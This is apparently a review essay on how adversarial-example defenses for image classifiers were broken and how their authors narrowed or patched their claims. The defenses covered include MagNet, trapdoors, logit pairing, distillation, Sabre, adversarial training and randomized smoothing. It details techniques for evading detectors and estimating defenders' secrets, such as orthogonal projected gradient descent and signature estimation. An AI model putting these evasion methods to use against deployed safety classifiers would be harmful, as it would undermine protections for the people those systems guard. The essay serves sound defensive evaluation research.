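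In their hardest test, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the weights of a network trained on transformed images, but the attacker computed each attack as if the system would not transform the image first. With image quilting, accuracy fell from about 70% without an attack to between 31% and 40%, depending on the attack. They acknowledge that the attacker's ignorance of the transformation gave them an advantage over a rival method, and they leave attacks designed for their transformations to future work. But they once describe three of the transformations as fairly robust "in the white-box setting" when discussing this test. Athalye and colleagues counted the paper among those that claimed white-box robustness, but its experiments support only a claim about attackers who ignore the transformation.

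### Hiding the details of a random process

Guo and colleagues responded to the white-box break by suggesting that the defense might be stronger if attackers did not fully know the quilting process. Athalye and colleagues cited this as a personal communication in a footnote to their 2018 paper. Such an attacker could know that the system uses quilting and lack only some of the details. The new claim is therefore narrower than white-box robustness but broader than anything Guo and colleagues had tested.

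Whether the suggestion helps depends on which details are secret. For each small patch of the incoming image, the defense finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million clean ones and picks one of them at random. Hiding those random picks wouldn't help, because the attack had already succeeded without knowing them. The defender could still hide the contents of the database and settings such as patch size, and could change them fairly easily.

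An attacker might not need the defender's own patches, however. Guo and colleagues drew theirs at random from ImageNet's training pictures, which other researchers can also obtain. An attacker could build several databases in the same way and look for an image that fools the classifier with all of them. This may work because two databases of a million patches each will usually contain similar matches for the same piece of sky or fur, as they must for quilting to leave the picture recognizable. But a small change to a patch can change which stored patches are closest to it, so an image that fools the classifier with one database might not fool it with another. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Athalye and colleagues report testing this, so the narrowed claim remains a conjecture.

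### Hiding the parameters

A similar experiment does exist for the defense MagNet. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) stated the limit of its claim in advance and compared what it kept secret from attackers to a cryptographic key. The defense uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They are trained only on ordinary images, so they should reconstruct ordinary images accurately and unusual ones poorly. MagNet rejects an image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Otherwise it passes a reconstructed version to the classifier, because reconstruction should remove small adversarial changes.

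Meng and Chen did not claim white-box robustness. When they ran an attack with full access to the reconstruction step, every adversarial example got past the defense, and they doubted that anyone knew how to prevent this. They instead proposed a grey-box attacker who knows the defense's architecture, training data and settings but not its parameters. They had already included this definition in the version they presented at a security conference in autumn 2017, shortly before the attack that broke the defense appeared that November.

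To make its parameters less predictable, MagNet chose at random from eight autoencoders, which were trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for resembling one another. Accuracy was about 0% when an attack targeted the autoencoder that MagNet then used, and above 90% when MagNet used a different one. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what one would expect if MagNet used a different autoencoder seven times in eight and was 92% accurate in those cases.

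This figure holds only if the attacker tries once. If MagNet picks an autoencoder at random for each image and the attacker submits the same adversarial example ten times, the chance that the example reaches the vulnerable autoencoder at least once is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%.

The attack was also weak. It targeted one autoencoder at a time, although Meng and Chen had pointed out that an attacker might look for an image that fools every autoencoder. Meng and Chen removed MagNet's detectors for this test because the attack software could handle only one network. They then set the attack to its lowest confidence level, because the detectors would normally have caught high-confidence examples. But high-confidence examples are better at fooling models other than the one they were made for, as Meng and Chen explain elsewhere in the paper.

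Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept to the grey-box threat model. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that fooled all of them, by minimizing

‖x' − x‖² + c × (classifier losses, summed over the reconstructions) + d × (detector losses)

The first term keeps the change small. The second is low when the classifier gives the chosen wrong label after each reconstruction, and the third is low when no detector flags the image. The researchers made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's to leave a margin for error. They then tested the images on a separate set of autoencoders that they had not used in the search. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images.

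The attack did have to change the images more than it would against an undefended classifier. The average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner give no figures for an attacker who knows MagNet's parameters, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to secrecy. Hiding the parameters did not stop the attack. Retraining the autoencoders would not have helped much either, because the images already worked on autoencoders that the attacker had never seen. Carlini and Wagner do not report a response from Meng and Chen.

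Even if MagNet's claim is narrowed further, to attackers who don't know about the defense, there is evidence against it. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked the undefended classifier and then tried the resulting images on the defended one. They measured changes to an image by ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixel values. The images easily got past MagNet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen had tested three other distance measures, but they had also presented MagNet as independent of how adversarial examples are generated, so they can't easily dismiss this attack as outside their claim.

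### A secret that ordinary attacks reveal

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) came closer to Kerckhoffs's idea of a key. Its defense adds a deliberate weakness, called a trapdoor or honeypot, to a model and watches for inputs that exploit it. The defense assumes the attacker has the model's weights but not the training data or the detector. The paper addresses leaks explicitly: "If ever compromised, the trapdoor and filter can both be reset."

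To create a trapdoor, the defender adds a faint pattern to some training images and teaches the model to give them a particular wrong label. An attacker who searches for a small change that produces the same label should then be drawn toward this easy solution. The defender records the trapdoor's signature, which is the average of the model's internal activations over many images containing the pattern. If g(x) is the list of activations for image x and S_Δ is the signature, the detector flags x when

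cos(g(x), S_Δ) > φ

The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The defender sets the threshold φ according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

With a trapdoor for every label and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples from each of six standard attacks, on four image collections. Even when Shan and colleagues let the attacker know the exact trapdoor pattern and train it out of a copy of the model, at most 6.7% of the examples made on the copy worked on the original. They concluded that trapdoors were "robust against a variety of known countermeasures". They also proved that images with activations similar to the trapdoor's would fool the model, but noted that this didn't prove attackers would always find such images.

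The defense came with two claims about adaptive attackers, one for those who knew the signature and one for those who had the model but not the signature. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, lists both as claims about the version he attacked, so the second, narrower claim was not a response to his results. He had offered to test the defense after a conference accepted the defense paper, and Shan and colleagues gave him their code.

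Carlini measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. His first attack combined two goals in a weighted sum, causing a wrong label and avoiding detection. Shan and colleagues had tried the same kind of attack without success, but Carlini's version reduced the AUC to 0.46, and he couldn't explain the difference.

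His second attack worked on one goal at a time. If the model still labelled the image correctly, he pushed it toward a wrong label. Once the label was wrong, he used the remaining steps to evade the detector. To stop the first kind of step from undoing the second, he removed the part of it that would affect the detector. If u is the direction that increases the model's error and v is the direction that makes the image more suspicious, the remaining step is

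u − (u·v / v·v) × v

This is at right angles to v, so a small enough step leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. The AUC fell to 0.02, meaning the detector nearly always rated ordinary images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught none of the adversarial examples.

An attacker who didn't know the signature could estimate it. Since ordinary attacks tend to fall into the trapdoor, Carlini proposed generating many ordinary adversarial examples A(x) and averaging their activations:

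S̃ = E[g(A(x))]

The attacker then uses S̃ in place of the real signature. The more reliably the trapdoor catches ordinary attacks, the more accurate this estimate of the secret signature should be. Carlini concludes that the defense fails against this attacker too, although he doesn't give a separate AUC. Resetting the trapdoor would protect the model only temporarily, because an attacker with the new model's weights could repeat the estimate.

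Shan and colleagues conceded that the attacks broke the basic version and described them in their final paper. They considered the computing time reasonable for an attacker. They modified the defense so that it compares only a random selection of neurons with the signature, and the defender can switch quickly between selections. The new version can also have several trapdoors for each label. They called their results preliminary and left stronger attacks to future work. Carlini did not analyze the modified version and called its robustness an open question.

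The following year, he and others tested a version with randomly selected neurons. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) developed his alternating attack into a general method for evading detectors. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack succeeded on 100% of images, compared with a previously reported 2%, and the defense's creators confirmed that the images evaded their detector. Because the attacker had full access to the detector, the result refutes white-box robustness for the version tested, but it doesn't settle whether the defense would work if the defender kept the selection of neurons secret and changed it often.

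These attacks all use the model's gradients, so they would not refute a claim about attackers without the model's weights either. Shan and colleagues tested such an attacker, who sends queries and trains a substitute model on the answers. The substitute inherited the trapdoor, and the detector caught over 95% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute. This is encouraging, but they used the same six standard attacks, none of which tried to avoid the signature.

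### Which secrets could serve as keys?

| Secret | Can the defender change it? | Can the attacker manage without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the denoiser | no, except by replacing the defense | yes, by trying attacks on published defenses |
| Random choices made for each image (quilting, Pixel Deflection) | yes, every time | yes, by finding an image that works for most choices |
| Quilting database and settings | yes | untested |
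| MagNet's parameters | yes, by retraining | yes, by training similar autoencoders |
| Trapdoor signature | yes, by retraining with a new trapdoor | yes, by estimating it from the model |
| Selection of neurons in the modified trapdoor defense | yes, while the system is running | untested |

Most of these secrets are easy to change, which is the condition that gets the most attention in arguments from Kerckhoffs's principle, but changing them often makes little difference to the attack. With a good cipher, a message encrypted with one key looks like noise when decrypted with another. Two versions of an image defense can't differ that much, because both have to leave ordinary pictures recognizable to the same classifier or to one trained for the same task. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another trained for the same task, and Carlini and Wagner's result suggests that examples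 made for one version of a defense often fool other versions too.

For this reason, they recommend that anyone who claims grey-box robustness should attack a copy of the defense instead of an undefended model. For the modified trapdoor defense, an evaluator could know everything except the current selection of neurons, optimize an image against many random selections, and then test it on new ones. If the detector still caught most of these images, the selection would be functioning as a secret key. Language-model defenses that depend on a secret prompt need the same kind of test.

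Shan and colleagues themselves report a finding that gives some reason to doubt that the selection would pass. In one model, about 900 neurons chosen at random from almost any part were enough to detect more than 96% of adversarial examples. The defender therefore has a vast number of possible selections, but if nearly all of them flag the same images, an image that evades a few hundred selections may well evade the rest.

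## What happened when authors changed the goal, the attacker's budget or the defense itself?

Researchers can also respond to a break without relying on a secret. Some say they never meant their method as a defense, which withdraws the robustness claim. Others argue that the attack takes too much computation, which narrows the claim to attackers with less computing power. Still others modify the defense and keep the claim, which then applies to a different system from the one that failed.

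### A detector that was not meant as a defense

Ma and others proposed detecting adversarial examples by their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). They told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended the detector as a defense, but they had argued in their paper that it was hard to evade.

LID describes how an input's nearest neighbours are spread out. The detector finds the k ordinary images closest to the input and sorts their distances from r₁, the smallest, to rₖ. It then estimates

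LID = −1 / [(1/k) × Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]

If four neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is about 1.7. If they are at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is about 26. A high value means the neighbours are almost equally far away, as is typical in spaces with many dimensions. Ma and others measured distances between the network's internal activations at each layer. They found that adversarial examples from existing attacks had higher LID than ordinary images, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart.

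Their adaptive attack, which never succeeded, minimized

‖x − x'‖² + α × (ℓ(x') + LID-loss(x'))

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label and the LID-loss is low when the image looks ordinary to the detector. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the neighbours. Each step adjusts the image's distances to its current neighbours, but as the image moves, other images become its nearest neighbours, so the gradient is a poor guide to the best direction.

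The high-confidence images that fooled the detector also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% at a budget of 0.015. An oblivious attacker, who doesn't know about the detector, could have made the same images, so the claim by Ma and others would have failed even if they had limited it to such attackers.

Athalye and colleagues cite the remark about the detector's purpose as a personal communication, so it is unclear whether Ma and others held this view before they learned of the attack. Even without a defense, the paper by Ma and others still makes the scientific claim that adversarial examples tend to have a high LID. The high-confidence examples also count against a general version of that claim. Athalye and colleagues point out that a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of all adversarial examples.

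### An attack dismissed as too expensive

Xie and others proposed random resizing and padding as a defense. They thought that an attack over many sizes and positions would take too much computation and "may not even converge". Athalye and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% by sampling the random choices.

The estimate of how much computation the attack needs was wrong because an attacker doesn't need the exact average. Averaging over all 12,528 combinations of size and position at each of 100 steps would take about 1.25 million gradient computations per image. But if the attacker averages k random draws, the typical error is 1/√k of the error from a single draw, however many combinations there are. Thirty draws remove more than 80% of that error with less than 1/400 of the gradient computations.

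Xie and others therefore couldn't have made their claim hold by adding this limit to their threat model, because an attacker who can't compute the full average can still estimate it from samples.

### Adversarial logit pairing

An evaluation can also limit the attacker's computation even when the stated threat model does not. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) claimed robustness against white-box attackers with full information about the model, but its attacks on ImageNet took at most ten steps.

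Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to each class before it converts them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training:

λ × (1/m) × Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖²

Here f(xᵢ) and f(x̃ᵢ) are the lists of scores for an ordinary image and its adversarial version, m is the number of pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to teach the network that the two images are nearly the same, in addition to belonging to the same class. With a budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier defense.

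Kannan and colleagues counted only attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label. They cited Athalye and colleagues' recommendation for ImageNet, but that recommendation was for testing attacks, not defenses. Producing a specific wrong label is harder than causing any error, so a defense that prevents only the first achieves less. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) pointed out this difference in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, but kept the narrower goal for their main test because Kannan and colleagues had stated it in advance.

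The defense failed even at that goal when Engstrom and colleagues attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of attack steps from 20, the released code's default, to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When the attacker could aim for any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%. The training had made the model's error change more unevenly around each image, so gradient descent needed more steps to find an adversarial example but still found one.

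Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues said they were still investigating those models. The response from Kannan and colleagues left the attacker, the budget and the goal unchanged, so it did not narrow the claim. They objected that the attack had tested the wrong model, which outsiders could not check without the unreleased ones.

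In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained new models with logit pairing, partly because Engstrom and colleagues had tested only one model, and it did not use the combination that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended. That combination trains on half ordinary and half adversarial images and adds the pairing penalty. Mosbach and colleagues also tried training on adversarial images alone. The table shows accuracy under their strongest attacks, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

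| Dataset | Half adversarial | Half adversarial, with pairing | All adversarial | All adversarial, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

With the recommended mixture, pairing raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. With adversarial images alone, it made almost no difference on two datasets and lowered accuracy on MNIST. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released and reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%.

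The evidence so far is therefore consistent with a much smaller claim, that pairing adds a few points to one kind of adversarial training. But Mosbach and colleagues, who reported this gain, were not sure it was real robustness. Pairing might only have made adversarial examples harder for their attacks to find.

### When should the cost of an attack count?

Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, such as allowing fewer than several thousand steps. Such a limit would exclude some attacks that need very little computing time, including one of theirs against Defense-GAN, which ran for 50,000 steps but took less than a minute per image. Engstrom and colleagues similarly argued that logit pairing made their attack take more steps but did not make the model more robust.

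Mosbach and colleagues' tests of two other methods from the logit-pairing paper give the opposing view more support. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar scores to random pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalizes large scores. Both take less computation because they don't require adversarial examples during training. On MNIST, a standard 40-step attack left clean logit pairing with 62.4% accuracy. An attack with 200 larger steps reduced this to 29.1%, and repeating that attack from 10,000 random starting points reduced it to 4.1%. For some images, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example.

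The full attack allows up to two million gradient computations per image, 50,000 times as many as the standard one. This is practical on a small digit classifier, but the same increase could deter an attacker if each computation used a large model or each success was worth only a few cents.

Cryptography offers a better argument for counting the computation an attack requires. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, but cryptographers still consider the cipher secure because no real attacker can do this. Adding one bit to the key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. If a defense for image classifiers made attacks harder in this way, it would be valuable even though adversarial examples still existed within the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on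 attackers, but that objection wouldn't apply to a computing limit far beyond any real attacker's means.

It is hard to show that an attack must take a lot of computation. The computation used by the best known attack is only an upper bound on what the best possible attack needs, just as measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. Xie and others overestimated the computation needed because they hadn't considered sampling. For clean logit pairing, better attack settings more than halved accuracy with only five times the computation. Nobody has shown that finding the remaining adversarial examples requires 10,000 restarts, and a better search might find them sooner. These defenses survived a few months of attempts to find such shortcuts, compared with decades for ciphers.

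A claim that limits the attacker's computation can still be testable. Researchers could claim, for instance, at least 60% accuracy against any white-box attack that uses up to a million gradient computations per image. An evaluator would then look for the most efficient attack within that limit, and any attack that pushed accuracy below 60% would refute the claim. Plotting accuracy against the attacker's computation would be more informative, because readers could judge for themselves how much computation a real attacker would use. Kannan and colleagues tested their defense with ten attack steps, but this doesn't support such a claim because they never argued that attackers would stop there.

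### Defensive distillation and its replacement

Defensive distillation is an earlier defense that its developers eventually changed. Papernot and others introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) and reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks to less than 0.5% on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

The method trains two networks with the same architecture. The first learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns from the probabilities that the first one assigns to each class. If zᵢ is the score for class i, the network computes its probability as

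pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature T makes the probabilities more even. The developers raise T for training and set it back to 1 when they use the second network.

This change of temperature makes the gradients almost useless. Suppose there are two classes and T is 20 during training. To be 99.3% confident, the network needs a difference of 100 between the two scores, because 100/20 = 5 and e⁵/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.993. When T returns to 1, the same difference gives the wrong class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A small change to the image barely changes that probability, so an attack that relies on the probabilities gets almost no information about how to alter the image.

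Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made the scores smaller again before converting them into probabilities. In the example, dividing both scores by 20 restores a usable gradient and doesn't change which score is higher, so an image that fools the adjusted network also fools the real one. With this and two other minor changes to a standard attack, they made the network assign a wrong label they had chosen to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

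Also in July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense stopped both the attack used in its original evaluation and the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. This result and Carlini and Wagner's can both be true, because it covers only those two attacks and an attacker can modify either one. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

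In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) conceded that attackers could evade the original defense and explained how. The defense had hidden the model's gradients without removing its errors, so optimization attacks could still find those errors. Attackers could also make adversarial examples on an undefended model and use them against the defended one.

Their new version keeps T at 1 throughout and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious images. The first network processes each training image 20 times, with different neurons switched off at random. If its scores vary a lot, the network is uncertain about the image. Let u be this variation divided by the largest value found for any image. The second network then learns from these labels:

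correct class: 1 − 0.9u
outlier class: 0.9u

An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The second network should therefore learn to treat images unlike its training data as outliers. Papernot and McDaniel also added a training penalty to deal with very small changes.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the new version only on MNIST. It was 97.28% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it labelled fewer than 1% of them as outliers. It corrected or flagged a large share of adversarial examples from two older attacks when the ℓ2 change was below 4. They acknowledged that an optimization attack from Carlini and Wagner's work could still evade it at some settings. Attacks transferred from other models did about as well as white-box attacks, which they took as a sign that the new version was less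 likely to mask gradients.

They had changed the method and narrowed their claim to some robustness near ordinary images, with a known gap. They also called their evaluation preliminary. Carlini and Wagner's results on the old version don't refute the new claim, but the new evaluation doesn't strongly support it either, because it used three existing attacks and none designed for the new training method.

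### Sabre and its successive patches

Papernot and McDaniel published a description of their changes, while the developers of Sabre, a defense accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, mostly changed the code. Almost everything known about the Sabre developers' exchange with Carlini comes from two pieces he wrote in 2024, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* and the attack paper *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

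Sabre processes an image to remove adversarial noise before classifying it. Carlini became suspicious because the published results included a mathematically impossible accuracy figure and showed higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%). According to Carlini, the developers replied that Sabre had made the images easier to classify by removing noise. He objected that leaving the image unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. Every attacker can do that, so accuracy under the best attack can't be higher than 83%.

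The cause was an error in the evaluation code. The code used BPDA, which is meant for steps without a useful gradient. Sabre's processing already had a useful gradient, so BPDA's approximation only weakened the attack. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The developers told Carlini that their original code was incomplete, and they released a new version. It added a step, not described in their paper, that rounds pixel values. The attack now needed BPDA but didn't use it, so Carlini added it, again by changing one line.

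The effect of the rounding depends on the images. The code sets the number of decimal places based on the perturbation budget. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, it rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1. Most pixels in MNIST digits are already close to black or white, so the rounding removes a change of 0.3. At a budget of 0.031, common for CIFAR-10, the code rounds to one decimal place. If pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker can push about six in ten of them across a rounding boundary, and the rounding turns a change of at most 0.031 into one of 0.1.

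When Carlini reported the second break, the developers replied that this version was also incomplete and needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10. He writes that he emailed them six times over six weeks and appealed to the conference's program chairs, but received neither the code nor a description of the change. He published his account on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. New code arrived later that month, with a patch of about 300 lines. He broke this second revision by disabling one line, which was his third break of the defense.

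The developers maintained that the added components were not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper had no room for them. Carlini disagrees, arguing that if the rounding is fundamental, the paper should have described it, and if it isn't, the method is insecure without it. The second point is hard to dispute, because the version without rounding had 0% accuracy. The developers' response, which Carlini includes in his paper, addresses only his criticism of the original evaluation and not his later attacks.

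Sabre's developers changed their system without narrowing their claim or changing the attacker. That is legitimate, since most software needs repairs, but a repaired defense needs a new test. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test data used to evaluate a model. Once developers have used an attack to modify their defense, they have in effect trained on it, and they need a new attack to test the result. Each version of Sabre failed its first such test, so there was little reason to expect the next one to pass. The conference's reviewers had approved a paper that didn't mention rounding, so their approval didn't cover the versions that relied on it.

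## Which narrow claims held up, and what made them testable?

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses in 2018, and only the two forms of adversarial training kept their reported accuracy. Of those two, only the ordinary form was said to provide much robustness. The original claim for it was narrow, covering one way of measuring a change to an image and one perturbation budget per dataset.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

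Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first defined the attacks they wanted to stop and then derived a training method from the definition. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the network's output is. Adversarial training instead tries to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

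S is the set of allowed changes, here every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ in S that most increases the loss for an image x with label y. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss for an image were close to zero, no change in S could fool the network on it, however the attacker searched. The threat model is therefore part of the training method, and any guarantee covers only changes in S.

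Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the attacker's problem with projected gradient descent and then updated the weights using the altered images. For CIFAR-10 they used seven attack steps of two brightness levels each and changed each pixel value by at most eight levels in total.

This works only if gradient descent gets close to the maximum loss. To check, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

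Training against a weaker, single-step attack failed when the perturbation budget was large. The network learned to handle the few kinds of change that the attack produced but had no robustness against projected gradient descent. Thermometer encoding later had a similar problem.

The table shows how accurate their larger CIFAR-10 network was with a budget of eight brightness levels.

| Attack | Accuracy |
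|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Single step, white-box | 56.1% |
| 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, on a network with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Attacks with more steps lowered accuracy more, and attackers who had the network's weights did better than those who didn't, so these results have none of the warning signs of masked gradients. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack their networks. When Athalye and colleagues did so in 2018, they measured 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about the same as the original figure.

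The experiments support the claim that the network correctly classifies slightly under half of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to eight levels. Some of the paper's language goes further, describing a security guarantee that would protect against "any adversary" and suggesting that secure neural networks are within reach.

That claim does not cover even a slightly different attacker. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited robustness when the attacker's budget uses another distance. Mądry and colleagues had reported more encouraging results for MNIST, where a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 stayed fairly accurate under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5. But they tested this only with projected gradient descent, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the network's ℓ2 robustness.

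### Randomized smoothing

The 47% figure also depends on nobody having found a better attack. A certified defense comes with a proof instead. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved an exact guarantee for a method that others had proposed. The method makes many copies of an image and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. An ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the defended system returns the most common label.

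Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The system's label then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 distance below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability p into a number of standard deviations from the mean on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 2.05 for 98% and about −2.05 for 2%.

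Suppose σ is 0.25, 98% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", and the other 2% all get "dog". Then R is 0.125 × (2.05 + 2.05), or about 0.51. An attacker who changes the image by less than that distance cannot change the label the system gives it.

The proof considers what an attacker's change does to the noisy copies. Changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of copies by d. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would suffer most from this shift, among all those that label at least 98% of the original cloud "cat". The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its share of "cat" labels falls to

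Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

In the example, this share is 85% when d is 0.25 and 52% when d is 0.5. It falls to 50% when d is about 0.51, where "cat" could lose its majority. The real classifier may well be less vulnerable than this, but it can't be more vulnerable. Since the proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, it covers attackers who know everything about it and have unlimited computing power.

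The guarantee covers a much narrower set of changes. The table shows results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system both labels correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small for images of this size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly can move each value by only a third of a brightness level. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows each value to move by eight levels. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

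Cohen and colleagues showed that the proof can't extend the guarantee beyond R, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same two probabilities would let the label change. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have since used other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and have also found negative results for smoothing.

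A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% risk of certifying too large a radius. Certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while labelling one without certifying it took 0.15 seconds because 100 copies were enough.

The system abstains if no label has a clear lead, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this. A change slightly smaller than R can bring two labels almost level, so the system usually abstains even though the leading label hasn't changed. The attacker gains nothing if a content filter blocks every image on which it abstains, but succeeds without violating the guarantee if the filter lets those images through.

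Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to experiments where both are possible. But in early 2019 they judged that the best defenses without proofs often had far greater estimated robustness. Researchers therefore had to choose between a proven claim about tiny changes to an input and an uncertain claim about larger ones.

### Do real attackers make small changes?

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing both assume that the attacker starts with an ordinary image and may alter it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could see, and found no compelling example.

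Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the changes don't have to be subtle. Spammers can design an image from scratch instead of altering an existing one. Many papers mention attackers who subtly alter a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but it would be easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

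Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this attack easier by raising the error rate on such images. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used, that rate was 4.8% with ordinary training and 12.7% with adversarial training.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argued that the number of errors usually matters less to security than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. In his view, the right trade-off depends on the conditions in which people will use the model, including how often attackers are present.

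The CIFAR-10 figures can be used for a rough calculation. Suppose that a share q of all images come from white-box attackers with a budget of eight levels, and that the network with ordinary training gets all of those wrong. Adversarial training gains 45.8 percentage points on the attackers' images and loses 7.9 on the rest. If all errors are equally costly, it is worthwhile when

45.8 × q > 7.9 × (1 − q)

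which means that q must be above about 15%. Few systems face that many attacks, although a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defense by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ limit, against less restricted attacks. In one, they changed background pixels by any amount but left the digit and the pixels around it alone. A person could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a random straight line across the image and typically found an error within six attempts.

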